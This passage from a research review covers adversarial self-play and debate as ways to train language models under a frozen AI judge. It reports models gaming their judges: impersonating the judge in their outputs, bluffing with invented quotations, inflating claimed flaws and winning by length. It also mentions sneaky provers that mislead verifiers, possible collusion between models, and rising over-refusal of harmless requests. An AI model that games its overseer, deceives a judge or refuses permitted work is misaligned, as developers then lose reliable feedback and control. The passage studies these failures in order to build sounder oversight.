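*Reflections and Fragments* proves that when the attacker and defender have separate adapters, updating one player doesn't change the other's adapter. The players still aren't independent, because each determines what the other trains on. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training converges or that the defender becomes safe. In the paper's multi-turn experiments, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 15.4% to 7.3% for a Qwen3.6 model, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. The judge was a frozen copy of the same base model, so it may share the players' blind spots.

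Separate adapters are probably the better default, mainly because they add little overhead and the developer can leave the attacker out of the released model. The measured gradient conflict is too small to be a strong reason for using them on its own.

### Choosing a checkpoint

When both players learn, the final defender isn't necessarily the best one. Bullwinkel and colleagues (June 2026) save the defender when the attack reward first levels off. This is convenient because the run already records that reward.

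A plateau may mean that the defender has become robust, that the attacker has collapsed onto a strategy that no longer works, or that the judge is failing to flag harmful answers. In the GPT-Red runs, attack success recovered after dips, so a defender saved at the first dip could miss later improvements.

The plateau is therefore most useful for choosing which defenders to test. A developer can save several versions of the defender around that point and compare them using attacks from outside the run, a different judge, and a separate set of harmless requests. To estimate the chosen defender's safety, the developer then needs attacks that weren't used to choose it.

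## Debate before a frozen judge

Debate keeps the judge's weights fixed and adds a critic's objections to the judge's input. A judge that would have missed an error may recognise it once a critic has pointed it out. The developer needs no new labels, because the critic's reward also comes from the judge.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents by self-play in such a game, with a human as the judge. OpenAI explained at the time that a weak judge might be enough, because agents who disagree about an argument too long for the judge to follow can narrow the dispute to simpler and simpler claims until the judge can settle one directly. In a dispute over a 40-line proof, for example, they might end up arguing only about whether line 23 follows from line 22.

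Whether a critic helps depends on how it changes the judge's two acceptance rates. In this invented example, half the generator's answers are right. The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers, given earlier as J/σ, measures how strongly training favours the right ones.

| The judge reads | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Gap in advantage | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
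| Solution only | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.87 | – |
| Solution and accurate critique | 85% | 20% | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Solution and exaggerated critique | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The critic gets more reward for the exaggerated critique, even though the accurate one helps the judge give better training feedback. Both players in a debate may therefore exploit the judge, and the developer has to guard against both.

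### Earlier experiments and what they froze

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts and then froze it as the judge. Their debaters, based on Llama-3-8B, argued for opposite answers to questions about a short story. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judge had to rely on their arguments and quotations. The researchers trained the debaters with a version of DPO that used the judge's confidence as the reward.

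Training raised the debaters' win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%. The judge also chose the right answer four percentage points more often when it read debates between the trained models. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a "consultant" to persuade the judge without an opponent, the consultant became more convincing but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted 70% less.

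Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases when it read arguments that two opposing consultants had written without seeing each other's. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater its side, so their experiment tested whether debate helps a judge, not whether it teaches a generator to find better answers.

Prover-verifier games are similar, but the reward also depends on known answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains one model, the prover, in a helpful role and a sneaky role. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that do. The verifier stays frozen while the prover trains. Before the next round, the verifier trains on solutions from the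 provers of all previous rounds.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the tax at 20 percentage points on grade-school maths, with 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

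To avoid the tax, Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness and freeze it. They then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a prover trained in the older way reached 22.3%. That prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

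| Experiment | Frozen | Trained | Known answers in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Judge, throughout | Debaters | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Verifier, within each round | Prover, and verifier between rounds | Yes |
| Kim and Lee | Solver, throughout; verifier, within each round | Translator, and verifier between rounds | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Judge, throughout | Generator and critic | No |

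### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a way to train the generator. As described earlier, one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both generator and critic, and a weaker frozen judge gave the two roles opposing rewards. The comparison runs either used the same judge without a critic or replaced the judge with a program that checked answers against the known ones.

For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random. It samples the earlier turns once, draws several versions of the chosen turn and plays each through to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update, so about half of each batch trains the generator and the other half trains the critic. After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's answers improve.

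Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined steadily. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60% of the way through. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

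With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. Late in training, the generator no longer impersonated anyone, but it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
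| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Replacing the judge with the known answers would have raised peak accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.1. The share of the gap recovered is therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1/4.7 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is quite uncertain because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. If the true peak with known answers were at its lower bound, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

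How long accuracy stays near its peak matters more than how high the peak is. If accuracy rises and then falls during training, a developer needs known answers to find the best checkpoint, but debate is meant for tasks without known answers. If accuracy plateaus instead, the developer can stop at almost any later point and still get a good model.

Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the single-player learning rate to keep the two players stable, which complicates the comparison. If exploitation took four times as long at that rate, impersonation would reach 90% only at 120% of the run's length, after training had ended. The experiment has no single-player run at the lower rate to rule this out. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because accuracy declined soon after its peak without a critic, but with one it held for one and a half times as long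 as it had taken to get there.

### Keeping the critic from winning by length

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. The critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

Penalizing text beyond a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at length. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. It used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because conceding reduced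 its reward.

Several alternatives failed:

- Frozen critics, and debates that could end in a draw, did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse.
- When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the generator learned to exploit it faster than when it judged a single solution. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.
- When the generator had to present its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

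The result for pairwise judging contrasts with AdvGame's, where comparing outputs produced safer defenders than scoring them separately. The tasks and algorithms differ, so a developer shouldn't assume that pairwise verdicts are harder to exploit.

Kenton and colleagues also tested the critic's own ability by freezing the generator and using the known answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The critic can apparently recognise many errors that it can't get the judge to accept, either because critiques rarely change the judge's verdicts or because those verdicts are too noisy to learn from.

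### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could then rarely solve a problem by itself. Without a critic, the generator exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and letting the generator answer the critic slowed it further. Accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with the rebuttal. With the rebuttal, training against the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary debate against the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

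The arguments themselves were less encouraging. The critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the generator used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read a rebuttal, perhaps because the generator could point out invented quotations.

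When the prompt told the generator to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower, but training on the reward brought it back to about its usual peak, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change.

### Reading a cross-play table

A flat win rate in self-play doesn't show whether the players are improving. Cross-play can show this because it matches each player with earlier and later versions of its opponent. The table below gives invented win rates for the generator, using checkpoints saved at 20%, 25% and 30% of training.

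| | Generator at 20% | Generator at 25% | Generator at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 20% | 60% | 64% | – |
| Critic at 25% | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| Critic at 30% | – | 56% | 60% |

The diagonal is ordinary self-play, where the generator's win rate stays at 60%. Along each row, the critic is fixed and the win rate rises, so the generator is improving. Down each column, the generator is fixed and the win rate falls, so the critic is improving too.

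In the DeepMind run, the rows showed the generator improving until about 40% of training, which matches the plateau in accuracy. The columns showed the critic improving only until about 25%. After that, neither showed a consistent trend, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

The compared checkpoints were only 5% of training apart, too close to distinguish progress from a slow cycle like rock-paper-scissors. The rise in true accuracy shows that the generator improved, but there is no such measure for the critic. Pitting checkpoints from distant parts of training against each other, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red, would be a stronger test.

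### When the critic exploits the judge

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as generator and critic on maths problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the results for the judge alone and for known answers. But when each player had two turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

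The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It often agreed with the solution in its first turn, then reversed itself in its last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted this for longer but showed the same trend.

Accuracy can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse because GRPO and similar methods compare outputs for the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, right answers still receive more reward on average. The exaggerated critique in the first table leaves a weak signal like this, and training can continue as long as J stays above zero. If the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, the signal disappears.

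Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the task. The Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and so had the judge when it was the same model. The experimenters therefore limited the Qwen model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind problems were harder, and the generator could reason freely.

Critique length may matter at least as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows a critique several times longer than DeepMind's 50 to 150 words, and the DeepMind critic also dominated when it had no limit. Having the last word can't explain the difference alone, because DeepMind's critic also had it in the main runs. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the Qwen results come from a single seed.

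### When a critique is worth reading

A developer can test whether a critic helps before training anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests this with a strong model that solves code and logic problems, a second copy that critiques the solutions, and a weaker model that judges them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds competition maths. They measure the judge's performance with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of answers in that class that the judge identifies with the share of its verdicts for that class that are correct.

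| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Answer only | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
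| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as improved because they compare debate with a judge that reads both the answer and the solver's defence of it. That defence can mislead the judge. For gpt-oss on maths, it lowered the score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only restored the original score. In most training, the alternative to debate is a judge that sees only the answer. Against that baseline, a critique clearly helped in three pairings, helped somewhat in a fourth, and made little difference or did slight harm in the rest.

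In the code and logic tests, the critic helped only when it classified answers better than the judge did alone and the judge checked the critic's claims. With gpt-oss, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less often when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had verified the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

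Even a judge that benefits from the critic may be following it too closely. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder problems probably explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is largely accepting the critic's view without checking it. This helps while the critic is honest, but their tests don't show what happens once training rewards the critic for persuading the judge, because the critic could agree with the solution and wasn't rewarded for winning.

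Arcadia Alignment, a research group, put some pressure on both players without changing any weights. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The experimenters then simulated a generator that submits the best of n solutions by the judge's score, and a critic that submits the most damaging of m critiques. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked k from the bottom is chosen with probability

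(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top one has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, but choosing the most damaging critique gave almost no further improvement. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques produced most of the benefit. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

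This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result that frozen critics didn't help. But a frozen critic and a frozen judge together form another frozen judge, so a generator that trains for long enough can learn exploits that fool both. Best-of-n selection can't carry an exploit from one problem to the next, and with n = 10 it corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.4 nats. An ordinary critic may be enough for choosing among a few samples but not for a long training run. The DeepMind tests of frozen critics were preliminary, so a direct comparison is needed to test this explanation.

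One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a correct verdict can rest on a faulty argument. A program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a small network. After one critique failed to give a counterexample, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A more persuasive critique gave the example of a centre point with two neighbours, where it said the answer was 4 and the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does fail in this case, but the judge missed an error in the critique's own calculation. The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and then an average of four to reach the other.

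### Will debate scale better than updating the judge?

Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working as models improve, more so than retraining the judge. Retraining requires reliable labels for the generator's latest outputs, and these become harder to get as the outputs become harder to check. In debate, the critic has the same weights as the generator, so it improves as the generator does. The judge doesn't have to improve too if the players can narrow a dispute to a claim it understands.

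The weakened-judge experiment offers some support for the claim, since extra turns by the stronger model made up for much of what the judge had lost. But it varied the judge and kept the generator the same. A test of the claim would have to train increasingly capable generators against the same judge. It would also have to include a judge updated during training, which the DeepMind study did not.

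Earlier work gives mixed support. Elasky and colleagues cite a finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, so the critic's advantage may not grow. They also cite a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen model became stronger.

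A more capable critic may also get better at misleading the judge. The DeepMind protocol currently limits this by capping critiques at 150 words, but the cap leaves little room to explain a subtle error, and harder tasks will probably need longer explanations. Because the protocol allows only one short critique, it hardly tests the idea of narrowing a dispute step by step.

Narrowing is harder still because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. After confirming a flaw, the judge may therefore have to solve the problem itself, like a judge that answers first. Asking whether a particular step is valid would suit a weak judge better, but it would reward sound reasoning rather than correct answers alone.

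The DeepMind results also come only from competition maths, with a judge and generator from the same model family. On a question of taste or policy, there may be no decisive error for the critic to identify, and a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. Different tricks might also fool a human judge or an unrelated model. Kenton and colleagues propose using a more powerful model as the hidden check on such tasks, though a generator can fool that model too, as happened with the invented usage policies.

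Debate also assumes that both players are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They see debate as a way to keep a reasonably well-behaved model from learning to exploit its judge, not as a safeguard against one that already intends to deceive.
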